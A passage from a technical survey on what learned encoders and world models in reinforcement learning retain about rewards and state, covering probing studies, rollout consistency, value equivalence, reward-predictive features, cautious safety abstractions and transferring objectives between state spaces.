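| Return, camera images | 514 | 582 | 456 | 629 |
| Return, body measurements | 619 | 645 | 648 | 661 |
| Goal success, camera images | 40.3% | 41.6% | 39.9% | 41.3% |
| Goal success, body measurements | 26.4% | 30.4% | 39.0% | 38.0% |

TD-JEPA has a clear lead only in the first row, where predicting further ahead improved results and predicting for the agent's own policies improved them further. In the goal-reaching tests, TD-JEPA did about as well as the best alternative. Results also varied widely between the tasks being averaged. Working from images, TD-JEPA succeeded in 97% of trials in a medium-sized maze and 68% when moving one cube, but in only 3% with two cubes.

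A return depends on both how well the features fit the reward and how well the agent pursues the fitted reward, so these scores cannot show how much of each reward the features expressed. In a control experiment, separate encoders for states and tasks helped more often than they hurt, although a single shared encoder also did fairly well.

### Loosening the linear encoding

All these agents describe a reward by its correlations with a fixed list of features. Cetin and colleagues relax this by computing the description in stages. The first block of numbers uses ordinary features, and the features for each later block depend on the numbers already found:

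$$w_1=\mathbb{E}[r(s)B_1(s)],\qquad w_2=\mathbb{E}[r(s)B_2(s,w_1)],\qquad w_3=\mathbb{E}[r(s)B_3(s,w_1,w_2)].$$

These features are auto-regressive. Suppose there are four equally common states, two on the left and two on the right, and the task is to reach the first, so the reward is $(1,0,0,0)$. With the two fixed features $(1,1,-1,-1)$ and $(1,-1,1,-1)$, the best fit is $(0.5,0,0,-0.5)$. This fit correctly gives the first state the highest reward, but it gives the fourth a lower reward than the second and third, although the true reward is zero for all three.

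An auto-regressive agent can use the first feature to find that the reward is on the left, and then choose $(1,-1,0,0)$ as its second feature. The fit becomes $(0.75,-0.25,-0.25,-0.25)$, which is the true reward minus 0.25 everywhere. The constant does not affect which policy is best. With a matching second feature for the right side, two numbers can express a goal in any of the four states up to this constant.

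The agent still cannot represent every reward exactly. For example, $(1,-1,0,0)$ and $(0,0,1,-1)$ both have zero correlation with the first feature, so the agent must use the same second feature for both and cannot fit both exactly. Cetin and colleagues prove that two blocks can represent any rule for turning rewards into vectors, but the vectors have a fixed length. *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) notes that a vector of $d$ numbers holds less information than the space of reward functions, so encoding a reward this way is necessarily an approximation.

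Cetin and colleagues found in 2024 that auto-regressive features had a moderate effect, mainly on tasks that needed spatial precision. Performance at reaching goals with a simulated arm improved by 15% in relative terms. They concluded that the limits of the linear encoding were not the main obstacle in the environments they tried. Those were mostly locomotion and reaching tasks, so the conclusion may not carry over to rewards that depend on combinations of features, such as the robot's position and its flag.

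*Maximum Entropy Behavior Exploration for Sim2Real Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which aims to transfer policies from simulation to real robots, still uses the linear encoding, turning a reward into a task by linear regression on $B$. *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2026) addresses a different limitation, which concerns objectives that are not sums of rewards. For example, a user might want a robot to patrol two rooms equally often and unpredictably. An FB policy takes the action with the highest value, so a policy with an exact representation may still fail to produce the even mixture of actions that such an objective requires.

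## What trained encoders are found to contain

An objective given as a goal image or a weighted sum of features can depend only on information the encoder has kept. Researchers test what an encoder has kept by fitting probes to its latent states, altering those states to see how the model's predictions change, or comparing the model's predictions with what actually happens.

### Probes and interventions

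A probe takes a frozen latent state and produces an estimate $\hat y$ of some quantity $y$. Its usual score on held-out data is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(y-\hat y)^2\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(y)}.$$

The score is 1 for perfect estimates, 0 for always guessing the average, and negative for anything worse. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the latent numbers. A nonlinear probe, usually a neural network with one or two hidden layers, can also recover a quantity that the encoder stores nonlinearly.

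A low score doesn't prove that the encoder has dropped the quantity, because a better probe might still find it. Even a linear probe can fail for technical reasons. In a pilot for *Operator-on-F complements value-equivalence* (Vakalis, 2026), plain regression on a latent state of 768 numbers gave strongly negative scores for some quantities, so the later probes included a penalty on large weights.

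A probe's score is an average, so a high score can hide local failures. If an encoder confused positions only in one rarely visited corner of a table, the score for position would hardly drop. A high score also does not mean that the agent uses the quantity. A goal-image planner can almost ignore a lamp's state even when a probe recovers it perfectly.

Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, probed and intervened on two models that learn to simulate Atari games. IRIS turns each image into 16 tokens from a vocabulary of 512 and predicts the next tokens. DIAMOND generates the next image by gradually removing noise. Zhang took 10,000 frames per game, read the true positions and scores from the console's memory, and probed the layers of both models. The table gives the best layer's $R^2$ for Breakout, in which a paddle bounces a ball at a wall of bricks.

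| Input and probe | Ball, horizontal | Ball, vertical | Paddle | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | −1.31 | −0.48 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| IRIS, linear | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| IRIS, nonlinear | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| DIAMOND, linear | 0.81 | 0.57 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| DIAMOND, nonlinear | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.999 | 1.000 |

A probe can read the paddle's position and the score almost perfectly from raw pixels, so the models only had to preserve that information. Probes on raw pixels and on a network with random weights both predict the ball's horizontal position worse than guessing the average, so training made that position much easier to read. Even a nonlinear probe can only partly recover the ball's height, so a reward that depended on it would be hard to fit.

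In one of DIAMOND's decoder layers, the linear probe scored −0.27 for the ball's horizontal position and the nonlinear probe scored 0.91. A researcher with only the linear probe would have concluded that this layer no longer encoded the ball's horizontal position. The right probe depends on how the agent will use the latent state. An agent that fits rewards as weighted sums of latent numbers needs information that a linear probe can read, whereas a neural reward head can also use information that only a nonlinear probe can read.

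To test whether IRIS uses what the probes read, Zhang shifted its hidden state $h$ along the direction $\hat w$ that the linear probe had found for a quantity:

$$h' = h + \alpha \hat w.$$

Larger shifts changed the predicted tokens more, with correlations of at least 0.96. A large shift along the paddle's direction changed the predictions about 16 times as much as an equal shift along the ball's.

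Zhang concludes that the model uses these directions, but the evidence is weaker than the correlations suggest. Pushing a hidden state further in almost any direction would probably change the predictions more, and Zhang did not compare the probes' directions with random ones. The experiment also measured only how much the predictions changed. A stricter test would push the hidden state along the direction for the ball's position and check whether the predicted ball moved to the matching place. Even that would show only that the predictor uses the ball's position, since a planner or a reward head could still ignore it.

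### What reward training and latent prediction keep

If a simulator supplies the complete hidden state, researchers can compare encoders trained on different signals. *Reward, or the Observation Stream?* (2026) does this with TurboSens, a simulated turbofan engine. The engine's wear drifts slowly, and fouling, a layer of dust and deposits, masks it. The agent receives only noisy sensor readings, and its maintenance actions periodically clear the fouling.

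One encoder learned from reward through PPO (proximal policy optimisation), which adjusts a policy directly to increase its return. It tracked the fouling, which the policy had to react to, and discarded the wear. Another encoder, a JEPA, learned by self-supervised prediction on the sensor readings. It recovered the wear better, but its latent state did not vary with the fouling.

The JEPA result fits the tendency to encode slow features that Sobal and colleagues found, since wear is the slower of the two features. The PPO encoder would be inadequate if an operator later wanted to estimate the engine's remaining life, which depends on wear.

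The paper also tested training the JEPA encoder first, then freezing it while PPO trained a policy on top. This matched the reward of training everything with PPO and recovered the wear better. Training on both objectives jointly worked less well.

The frozen encoder's strong performance is surprising because the encoder was insensitive to fouling, which the policy supposedly had to react to. The encoder may have kept a trace of the fouling that was too faint for the probes to detect but enough for the policy to use. Or the default reward may allow a good maintenance policy based on other information, such as wear. Either way, equal performance on the default reward is weak evidence that the encoder would work for a reward that penalised fouling directly.

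In *From Offline Trajectories to Online Adaptation*, Campese and Moschitti pretrained a JEPA encoder on recorded play of the video game Pokémon Red, froze it, and then trained a policy with PPO. On 48 unseen starting states, the agent with the frozen encoder earned two to eight times the cumulative reward of agents with other encoders, which included a general image encoder, an encoder with random weights, and the same kind of encoder left fully trainable by PPO. Further training on reward therefore made the encoder less useful in new situations. But this encoder received the game's memory as well as its images, so it had direct access to much of the state that an encoder usually has to infer.

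### Comparing predicted futures with real ones

Probes examine one moment at a time, but a planner also needs the latent dynamics model to carry the information forward. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, whose definition of a faithful model requires both accurate latent dynamics and an encoder that merges no states, measure the dynamics with latent rollout consistency (LRC). They start the model at the beginning of a recorded episode, give it the recorded actions, and let it predict $H$ steps without seeing another observation. They then compare the predicted latent state $\hat z_H$ with the latent state $z_H$ that the encoder computes from the actual observations:

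$$\mathrm{LRC}(H) = R^2(z_H, \hat z_H).$$

A faithful model scores 100% at every horizon. A collapsed model can also score well, so they use the measure together with probes.

To see how the measures respond to known faults, they planned with the true simulator of CartPole, a pole-balancing task, and damaged one part at a time. Noise in the transitions lowered both consistency and reward, but the probes still scored 1 because the encoder was intact. Noise in the encoder sharply lowered consistency, but reward could stay high because small encoding errors grew over a long rollout before they affected the agent. Poor consistency therefore indicates a fault, but that fault may not harm planning.

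They then tested three kinds of trained model on CartPole, a pendulum, and Reacher, a two-joint arm. DreamerV3 learns from reconstructing its observations and from reward, TD-MPC2 from reward without reconstruction, and LeWorldModel from latent prediction alone. They trained four copies of each model for every task, from camera images and from the simulator's true state, and fitted nonlinear probes to the latent states. They report each probe's error as a percentage of a control probe's error with shuffled targets, so 100% means the latent state doesn't help predict the target.

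Position errors were between 0% and 7% in most conditions, and velocity errors were between 3% and 22%. Models given images had much larger velocity errors than models given the true state, probably because they had to infer speed by comparing frames. A goal such as making an arm arrive gently therefore depends on velocity, which these encoders represent less accurately than position.

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider tested this explanation on CartPole by giving the image models the true velocities. For LeWorldModel, the results were as follows.

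| Input | Consistency after 10 steps | Velocity error | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| True state | 100.0% | 0.7% | 757 |
| Three images | 96.7% | 10.2% | 151 |
| Three images and true velocities | 99.6% | 1.3% | 178 |
| One image | 79.4% | 130.4% | 171 |
| One image and true velocities | 99.3% | 1.3% | 195 |

Supplying the velocities almost eliminated the errors in the latent rollouts but barely improved the reward. The version given one image encoded no useful information about velocity, yet it earned slightly more reward than the version given three. Reward therefore cannot be used to rank these encoders. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider point out that swinging the pole up takes coordinated actions over a longer time than their rollouts cover, so accuracy over 10 or 30 steps may not be enough.

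A low return can also come from how the planner scores plans, even if the encoder is sound. In *Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data*, Vesessook and Yang studied planners of this type that replan before finishing each plan. If these planners score a plan by where it would end, they use a point that the agent never directly reaches. When Vesessook and Yang instead scored plans at the end of the part that the agent would carry out, performance recovered on Push-T and in two-room navigation.

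The reward-trained models showed the opposite mismatch: they earned high rewards, but their rollouts were inaccurate. With three images, TD-MPC2's consistency on CartPole was only 30% after ten steps. Adding velocities raised it to 81%, but the reward changed little. TD-MPC2 and DreamerV3 both learn policies, and Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider suggest that the models' training may permit task-specific shortcuts, or that their policy and value networks may contain predictive information that the latent dynamics model lacks. LeWorldModel has no policy network that could compensate.

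Missing velocity did not explain all the trouble with images. In another test, the researchers passed CartPole's true state through up to three layers of a fixed, invertible function that scrambled the information without removing any. LeWorldModel solved the task with no layers or one but failed with two. The probe's position error rose from about 0.5% with one layer to over 1.5% with two. The image model, which also failed, had a position error of just over 1%. Probe errors that look negligible can therefore accompany complete failure, although velocity errors may also have contributed to these failures.

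Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider conclude that none of the models solves its task by modelling the environment faithfully. The evidence for this is strongest for models that work from images. On CartPole, LeWorldModel with the true state scored 757 and was still 99.9% consistent after 30 steps, which is faithful enough for most purposes. They chose simple tasks to find counterexamples, so the results do not establish how often larger models fail.

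### Reward observability and planning failures

An encoder may store the information that a reward head needs in a part of the latent state that later observations cannot correct. Smolyanskiy and Shock (2026), in *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection*, propose a way to measure this. They studied LunarLander, a task in which a simulated spacecraft must land softly on a pad. Their model learned from 872 episodes flown by people. Its latent state consists of 256 numbers that serve as a memory and 16 that each new observation directly corrects.

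Their measure uses a linear approximation of the trained model around a given latent state. If $A$ describes how a small change in the latent state carries over to the next step, and $C$ how such a change alters the predicted observation, then a change $x$ alters the predicted observation $k$ steps later by $CA^k x$. Some directions $x$ alter none of the next 25 observations. The remaining directions, at right angles to these, form the observable subspace. Let $r$ be the gradient of the reward head, which is the direction in which the estimated reward rises fastest, and let $P$ project onto the observable subspace. The Reward Observability Fraction is

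$$\mathrm{ROF} = \frac{\|P r\|^2}{\|r\|^2}.$$

The measure is 1 if the reward head responds only to directions that observations can reveal, and 0 if it responds only to directions they cannot. Smolyanskiy and Shock prove that, in the linear model with Gaussian noise, the next observations carry no direct information about a direction outside the observable subspace, so an agent could learn about it only through its correlation with observable quantities.

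Comparing raw ROF between models means little, because ROF depends on how the latent coordinates are scaled. Suppose a latent state has two numbers, only the first of which affects future observations, and the estimated reward is their sum. The reward gradient is $(1,1)$, so ROF is 0.5. If the second number is stored in units that make it ten times larger, and its weight in the reward head is divided by ten, the model's predictions stay the same. But the gradient becomes $(1, 0.1)$ and ROF rises to 0.99.

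The first two versions of the paper claimed that ROF, or a composite score built on it, could predict how well an agent would perform and identify the best point in training without running the agent. The current version withdraws those claims. In five of eight training runs, the planner's return broke down as training continued, although the loss on held-out recordings kept improving. The original claim came from one run, in which the correlation between ROF and return was −0.71. Across further runs, the correlation ranged from −0.71 to +0.79. With a version of ROF that does not depend on scaling, the correlation was positive in 20 of 22 LunarLander runs and negative in all eight Reacher runs.

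Smolyanskiy and Shock also screened 108 summaries of other measurements that need only the model and recorded data, and none passed a test that corrected for the number tried. The most promising had a correlation of 0.82, but in 12 new runs its correlations with two measures of planning performance were −0.17 and −0.09. One model broke down when trained on one type of graphics card but not on another, with the same data, settings and random seed. They suggest that measurements on recorded data may miss the difference because the failure arises over hundreds of steps under the planner's own actions.

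Their most informative finding about reward concerns recorded crashes, which carry a 100-point penalty. The reward head estimated about −80 once the crash was in the model's input, but only −7 to −10 when the model had to predict the same crash 25 steps ahead. This happened in every run, including those that planned well, so it does not explain the breakdowns. It does show that a latent state may be almost useless for avoiding an event even when the reward is nearly readable from it afterwards.

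Under the principle of value equivalence, a model is good enough for planning if it gets rewards and values right, whatever else it gets wrong. To test whether checking rewards and values is enough, Vakalis directly compared reward errors with rollout errors in five released versions of TD-MPC2. These had been trained on many tasks, and Vakalis examined them on cheetah-run, where a simulated two-legged runner must go fast.

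For each recorded stretch of five steps, Vakalis let the model predict the final latent state $\hat z$ and compared it with the encoding $z'$ of what actually happened. The comparison uses a set of readings $f$ from the latent state, namely the model's own reward and value estimates and 16 directions in which the latent states vary most. The error for one reading is

$$e_f = \frac{|f(\hat z) - f(z')|}{\sigma_f},$$

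where $\sigma_f$ is how much that reading usually varies. The study calls the combined error over all the readings the operator error. The table compares it with the raw reward error and with the Bellman residual, a measure of how badly the estimated values of successive states fit together.

| Parameters | Return | Operator error | Reward error | Bellman residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 13.3 | 0.91 | 0.042 | 2.65 |
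| 5 million | 26.1 | 0.30 | 0.028 | 1.33 |
| 19 million | 91.5 | 0.28 | 0.053 | 2.78 |
| 48 million | 43.9 | 0.36 | 0.031 | 2.67 |
| 317 million | 0.9 | 2.62 | 0.091 | 6.73 |

The largest model earned almost no return, although its reward error was below 0.1. Its operator error was nearly three times the next highest. Ranking the five models by operator error nearly reverses their ranking by return (correlation −0.90). The correlation with return is weaker for reward error (−0.30) and the Bellman residual (−0.10).

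These correlations understate how informative the reward check was. The largest model also had the highest reward error and by far the highest Bellman residual. Whether a raw error of 0.09 is large depends on how much the rewards vary, and when Vakalis divided the reward errors by that variation, their correlation with return also became −0.90. Most of the operator error's advantage therefore came from scaling, but it can also be used to test models that have no reward head.

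All five returns were low, but the largest model's failure was specific to this task. On two others, walking and reaching, the model returned between about 800 and 930. Vakalis also compared LeWorldModel with a TD-MPC2 model trained only on cheetah-run, using the runner's body measurements and reward as the readings for both. LeWorldModel's error was 0.38 and TD-MPC2's was 0.84. This agrees with Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider's finding that a reward-trained model can have inaccurate latent rollouts, though this comparison also covers only one task.

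### Recovering the dynamics from values

If value equivalence is required for only one reward, many wrong models satisfy it. In a maze where the only goal is the exit, for example, a position's optimal value depends only on its distance from the exit, so a model can predict the wrong next position and still give the correct value if the distance is the same. Adding rewards rules out more of these models. In *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026) ask when the values an agent has learned for several rewards are enough to determine the true dynamics.

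Let $Q(s,a,g)$ be the value of action $a$ in state $s$ under the reward for goal $g$, and let $V(s',g)$ be the value of the next state $s'$. They define

$$M(g,s') = r(s',g) + \gamma V(s',g),$$

which is what arriving in $s'$ is worth for goal $g$. The Bellman equation, which links the value of an action to the values of the states it can lead to, then becomes

$$Q(s,a,g) = \sum_{s'} M(g,s')\, p(s' \mid s,a).$$

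For a fixed state and action, this is a set of linear equations, one for each goal, with the transition probabilities as the unknowns. The matrix $M$ has a row for each goal and a column for each state. If its columns are linearly independent, any $Q$ that fits the equations determines the transition probabilities uniquely. Linear independence requires at least as many goals as states, and Letcher and colleagues prove that almost every choice of that many reward functions provides it.

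Suppose an action can lead to three states, which are worth 0, 5 and 10 for one goal, and the agent values the action at 5. The action might lead to the second state with certainty, or to the first and third with equal probability. A second goal for which the states are worth 0, 10 and 0 distinguishes these cases, because the action is then worth 10 in the first case and 0 in the second. If three goals have linearly independent rows in $M$, the action's values for those goals determine all three probabilities.

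Deterministic dynamics need much less, because each action leads to exactly one state. The agent's values then only have to match one column of $M$, so it is enough that no two columns are equal. Almost any single reward function ensures this, but a reward of 1 at the maze's exit and 0 elsewhere may not, because positions equally far from the exit have equal columns. In intermediate cases, where each action can lead to at most $N$ states, $2N-1$ rewards are generally enough. Variety in the rewards helps. Letcher and colleagues give environments with four or more states in which the values of a single reward cannot determine the dynamics, even under every policy and every discount.

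The proofs led to a method called P-learning, which fixes the learned values and adjusts a model of the dynamics until the two satisfy the Bellman equation. If the columns of $M$ are not independent, the result depends partly on the initial guess. Letcher and colleagues tested P-learning on FourRooms, a grid of four connected rooms. When moves were deterministic, values for one goal were enough to recover the dynamics almost perfectly. A windy version, in which chance affects moves only locally, required values for four goals, and a version with random teleporting required values for 20.

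Reacher has continuous states, and the theorem for such tasks requires goals that cover the whole space. Letcher and colleagues trained an agent on only four goals, each a position for the arm's fingertip. The agent's values had an error equal to 57% of their variance. Yet the dynamics that P-learning extracted had an error of only 0.012% of the variance. P-learning looks for dynamics that make the values consistent with one another, which may be why errors in the values affected the result so little.

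An arm hardly moves in one step, so a model can achieve a low one-step prediction error just by copying the present state. The planning results are therefore stronger evidence. Letcher and colleagues trained new policies entirely inside the extracted model for three goals the agent had never had: a fingertip position twice as far out, a particular pair of joint angles, and a particular pair of joint velocities. All three policies were close to optimal in the real environment. No weighted sum of the original position rewards could have expressed the angle or velocity goals. Across networks of different sizes, agents with higher returns also yielded more accurate models; the correlation between return and model error was −0.98.

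In Mountain Car, a task in which a car must build up speed to climb a hill, Letcher and colleagues trained one agent on goals for position and another on goals for velocity. The models extracted from the two agents were about 42 times closer to each other than to the true dynamics. They take this as a sign that agents with very different objectives can encode similar models. But the two models share an error that did not come from the environment, so some of the agreement must come from the training or extraction method.

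These agents received the true state, and P-learning expressed the dynamics in the same variables, so the experiments don't test whether an image encoder would keep those variables. The matrix condition does indicate when reward training can lose a variable. Velocity affects where the arm will be next, so it affects the value of every position goal and therefore $M$. But if a lamp beside the arm affects neither movement nor any training reward, states that differ only in whether the lamp is on have equal columns in $M$. The values then contain no information about which action switches the lamp, however many position goals the agent has learned.

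The theorem does not cover this case because it holds for almost all reward functions, and one drawn at random would give the two lamp states different rewards. Designers do not usually draw rewards at random. Adding a little random noise to the reward of every state would satisfy the condition for a finite deterministic environment, and Letcher and colleagues did this successfully on FourRooms. But errors in the learned values can easily hide small differences between columns. The noise would also have to depend on whether the lamp was on, so the designer would have to include the lamp in the reward function's input.

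## Keeping an objective that training did not include

A designer who doesn't yet know the objective can keep more of the state than any one task needs, or guess what later tasks will depend on and train the encoder to keep that. The first option makes the latent state larger and harder to use, and the second fails if the guess is wrong.

### Keeping more than one task needs

The safest encoder for an unknown reward merges as few states as possible. A designer can get close to this by training a decoder to reconstruct the observation, or by planning in the features of a frozen image network, as DINO-WM does. DINO-WM's latent state has 75,264 numbers, almost 400 times as many as LeWorldModel's.

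In *Back to Parsimonious Latents*, Fu, Feng and colleagues (2026) argue that such features waste the model's capacity on details like wall colour and sofa texture. Their model, TC-WM, projects DINOv2 features and readings from the robot's body onto a much smaller latent state. A contrastive loss ties one part of this state to the body readings, a second loss trains the model to predict the next readings, and a linear decoder is trained to reconstruct the original features. Of the models compared on three robot-arm tasks, only TC-WM beat DINO-WM on all of them.

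They call the result "task-centric", but the task signal is the robot's joint positions, gripper state and similar readings, not a reward. Their definition requires the latent state to contain the present readings and to predict future readings as accurately as the full history does. Neither condition requires it to represent the lamp. Only the reconstruction loss could preserve the lamp, and that loss gives small details little weight. A linear encoder and decoder trained on reconstruction alone keep the directions in which the features vary most. If the background has a variance of 4 and the lamp has a variance of 0.1, an encoder with room for only one of them keeps the background.

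TC-WM kept more information than its definition requires. Linear probes recovered the full state, including object positions, more accurately from its latent states than from those of the other models. When Fu and colleagues removed the reconstruction loss, the latent state collapsed. When they removed the losses on body readings, the model's images stayed about as accurate, but planning succeeded less often. The smaller latent state lost some visual detail, and other models predicted images better on Push-T and two locomotion tasks. The method also needs body readings during training. For recordings that lack them, Fu and colleagues suggest substitutes such as several camera views.

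### Predicting sequences of rewards

If the designer can name some likely rewards, the encoder can learn to predict them. Lehnert and Littman (2019), in *Successor Features Combine Elements of Model-Free and Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, define a representation as reward-predictive if it determines the expected reward after any sequence of actions:

$$\mathbb{E}[r_t \mid s, a_1,\dots,a_t] = g_t(\phi(s), a_1,\dots,a_t) \quad \text{for all } t, s, a_1,\dots,a_t.$$

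One example is a grid with three rows and three columns, where entering any cell in the right-hand column earns a reward of 1. An encoder can merge the cells in each column into one state, because the row never affects the reward. From the left-hand column, the moves right, down, right earn 0, 0 and 1 in both the full grid and the three-state version.

The same encoder works if a later user rewards the left-hand column instead, but not if the user rewards the top row. Training on both the right-hand column and the top row would force the encoder to distinguish all nine cells. If both training rewards depended only on the column, the encoder would only have to distinguish the columns.

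The definition has a gap when outcomes are random. Suppose state $s$ leads to $u$ or $v$ with equal probability, while state $t$ always leads to $w$. In $u$, pressing the left button gives a reward of 1 and pressing the right button gives 0. In $v$ these rewards are swapped, and in $w$ both buttons give 0.5. Any sequence of actions fixed in advance has an expected reward of 0.5 from either $s$ or $t$, so the definition allows an encoder to merge them. But an agent that can see which state it has reached before pressing a button can earn 1 after $s$ and 0.5 after $t$.

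Lehnert and Littman's theorem closes this gap by requiring the encoder to preserve both the dynamics and the reward, so that it merges only bisimilar states. They prove that it is also enough for the latent state to determine the immediate reward and, through one matrix per action, its own successor features. If this holds for one policy that acts on the latent states, it holds for all such policies. The earlier methods compute successor features from features chosen in advance, so they have no such guarantee.

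When the predictions are only approximately right, the error in the expected reward at step $T$ is at most

$$\varepsilon_r + \varepsilon_p\, W \sum_{t=1}^{T-1} M^t,$$

where $\varepsilon_r$ and $\varepsilon_p$ are the largest one-step errors in the reward and the next latent state, $W$ is the size of the reward weights, and $M$ is the size of the largest transition matrix. With both errors at 0.01 and $W = M = 1$, the bound after ten steps is 0.1. If $M$ is 1.5, it is about 1.1, which is no use for a reward between 0 and 1.

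### Heads for reward and termination

Fujimoto, D'Oro and colleagues (2025), in *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, train an encoder this way in a full-scale agent, MR.Q. From the first latent state in a recorded stretch and the actions that follow, the model predicts several steps ahead. Its loss adds up three errors at each step:

$$\sum_{t} \big(\lambda_R L_{\text{reward}} + \lambda_D L_{\text{dynamics}} + \lambda_E L_{\text{end}}\big).$$

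The last term is the error in predicting whether the episode has ended. MR.Q uses these predictions only to shape the latent state, not to plan. Separate networks learn values and a policy from that state.

A termination head is useful when rewards are sparse. Suppose a robot earns 0 everywhere except at a distant goal, and its episode ends if it falls down the stairs. Before the robot has learned to reach the goal, its state representation hardly needs to include the stairs to predict reward, but it does need to include them to predict termination. That information would then be available if a later reward penalised falls. In MR.Q, the weight on the termination term is zero until the agent has experienced its first termination, so the term has no effect until the robot first falls.

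When Fujimoto and colleagues removed all three prediction losses and trained the encoder only through the value function, the average score on Atari games fell by 0.78, where 1 is the gap between random play and a human player. On control tasks scored out of 1,000, it fell by about 190 points with body measurements as input and by 70 with images. They removed the three losses together, so we can't tell from this experiment how much the reward head contributed.

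The form of the reward loss also mattered. MR.Q predicts a distribution over reward sizes. Replacing this with a squared-error loss lowered the Atari score by 0.79 but made little difference on the control tasks, probably because rewards in many Atari games are rare and vary greatly in size. A reward head therefore does not guarantee that the encoder will keep the information a rare reward depends on.

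Fujimoto and colleagues trained MR.Q separately for each task, with that task's reward. To prepare for an unknown reward, a designer would need a head to predict each reward in a chosen family. Yu and colleagues' auxiliary-target theorem would then guarantee only that the representation keeps distinctions that affect at least one of those rewards, now or later. Ollivier's criterion for choosing features can help the designer choose the family if future rewards resemble the random ones the criterion assumes.

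### Naming what rewards may depend on

A designer may know which variables a reward will mention without knowing the reward. Tamassia, De Smet and Marra (2026), in *Towards Zero-Shot Task Transfer with Neurosymbolic World Models*, add such variables to DreamerV3 as named symbols. In a grid world, for instance, the symbols are the agent's column and row. A small network estimates the probability of each symbol's value from the latent state, and the model computes the reward from those estimates alone:

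$$p(r \mid z) = \sum_{x} p(r \mid x)\, p(x \mid z),$$

where $z$ is the latent state and $x$ the symbols' values. If the network gives a probability of 0.9 to the goal's column and 0.8 to its row, the expected reward for being at the goal is $0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.72$. To set a new task, the user replaces $p(r \mid x)$ and leaves everything else alone. The rest of the latent state is still available for control. The direction the agent is facing, for example, affects where it moves next, although no reward refers to it.

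Each symbol has to match what it names. If the training goal is in column 4 and the network learns the symbols only from that reward, it could swap columns 1 and 2 throughout and still get every reward right. A user who then put the goal in column 1 would send the agent to column 2. Tamassia and colleagues therefore compared training in which the network received the true symbols at every step, only at a few places such as the room centres, or never.

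The researchers tested the models with full and partial labels on new goals in five environments, using a tree search with no further training. The model with full labels succeeded in 75.6% of trials and the one with partial labels in 69.6%. The same search with a perfect simulator succeeded in 79.3%, so most failures came from the limited search. When the agent instead practised the new task inside the model, full labels let it adapt almost immediately in all five environments. Without labels, the researchers had to mark the old recordings with the new reward and train new reward predictors, and the agent then adapted in four of the five. DreamerV3 mostly failed even with this relabelling.

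Every new goal in these tests was a position of the agent or of some boxes, which the symbols already covered. If a new reward depends on something the symbols do not cover, such as a lamp, the latent state may still contain it, but the user cannot state the reward in symbols. Adding a lamp symbol afterwards would require labelled examples and an encoder that had kept information about the lamp.

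A system can also wait until it has the goal before choosing what to keep in its state. *Reward Prediction with Factorized World States* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to turn text observations into objects with attributes, such as a mug whose location is "on the table". The model describes the goal in the same way, and the reward is the similarity between the two descriptions. Because the model receives the goal along with each observation, it can keep a lamp in the state when the goal mentions one.

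Reward is hard to predict outside the tasks a model was trained on. Shen and colleagues measured the error on a scale where 0 is a perfect match and 0.71 means no correlation with the true reward. Reward models trained on one of five text environments had an average error of 0.29 on that environment and 0.60 on the other four. A single model trained on all five averaged 0.28, so training on more environments did not reduce accuracy here, although it required about 350,000 training trajectories. Without any reward training, the object descriptions gave an error 60% lower than a reward model trained on other data, but only 8% lower than a language model asked to judge progress directly. The method also needs a language model at every step and observations that can be put into words.

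### Erring on the side of caution

For a safety constraint, the direction of an abstraction's errors matters. Ji and Filieri (2023), in *Probabilistic Counterexample Guidance for Safer Reinforcement Learning (Extended Version)*, build an abstraction in which every unsafe state the agent has visited must belong to an abstract state labelled unsafe, but safe states may share that label.

The method covers all known unsafe states with as few boxes as possible, while keeping the share of known safe states inside the boxes below a limit $f$. Suppose a robot on a line has visited positions 1 to 8 and found 4 and 6 unsafe. One box from 4 to 6 covers both, but it also contains position 5, one of the six safe positions (17%). If $f$ is 20%, the method uses this box and treats position 5 as unsafe. If $f$ is 10%, it needs two smaller boxes. The boxes cover positions 4 and 6 whatever the value of $f$,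 because treating an unsafe position as safe could cause an accident, while treating position 5 as unsafe only causes a detour.

The rule also applies to an encoder that has already lost information. For the robot whose encoder drops the flag, this means labelling cell R unsafe because it is sometimes occupied. If R is clear in 90% of episodes, the returns are as follows.

| Robot | R clear | R occupied | Average |
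|---|---|---|---|
| Sees the flag | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| Sees only its position, uses the average reward | 10 | −10 | 8 |
| Sees only its position, uses the one-sided rule | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The cautious robot gives up eight points on average to avoid the episodes with a penalty of ten. The rule does not recover the flag, so the robot has to avoid R even when R is clear. Such a rule forbids more as the encoder merges more states, and with a constant encoder, one accident would lead it to class every state as unsafe.

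Ji and Filieri use the abstraction to decide what the agent should practise. If the abstract model shows too high a chance of ever reaching an unsafe state, their method extracts a small part of the model in which that chance is too high. The agent trains offline on that part, with a penalty for each unsafe state, before returning to the real environment. To keep the model small, the method merges neighbouring abstract states that have the same safety label and nearly the same chances of moving to safe and unsafe states. This is close to an approximate bisimulation with the safety label in place of the reward. In preliminary experiments, the method reduced safety violations during exploration by an average of 40.3% compared with two standard algorithms, while achieving similar rewards.

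The caution applies only to dangers the agent has already found. Ji and Filieri's agent treats every state as safe at first and discovers dangers by running into them. In the example above, an unsafe position 9 would keep its safe label until the robot went there.

### Moving an objective to a new state space

An agent's model of the world can change after its objective is set. de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, considers an agent whose utility function assigns a number to each state in its model. When the agent adopts a better model, those states no longer exist, so it has to translate the utility function to the new model's states. Defining utility over sensor readings would avoid the problem, but de Blanc objects that a sensor reading is only a proxy for what the designer wants to happen in the world.

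His procedure applies to models with a finite number of hidden states. Matrices $T_0^x$ and $T_1^x$ give the transition probabilities for each action $x$ in the old and new models, and $A_0$ and $A_1$ give the probabilities of each sensor reading. The procedure looks for two matrices of probabilities. $F$ translates each new state into a mixture of old ones, and $G$ translates in the other direction.

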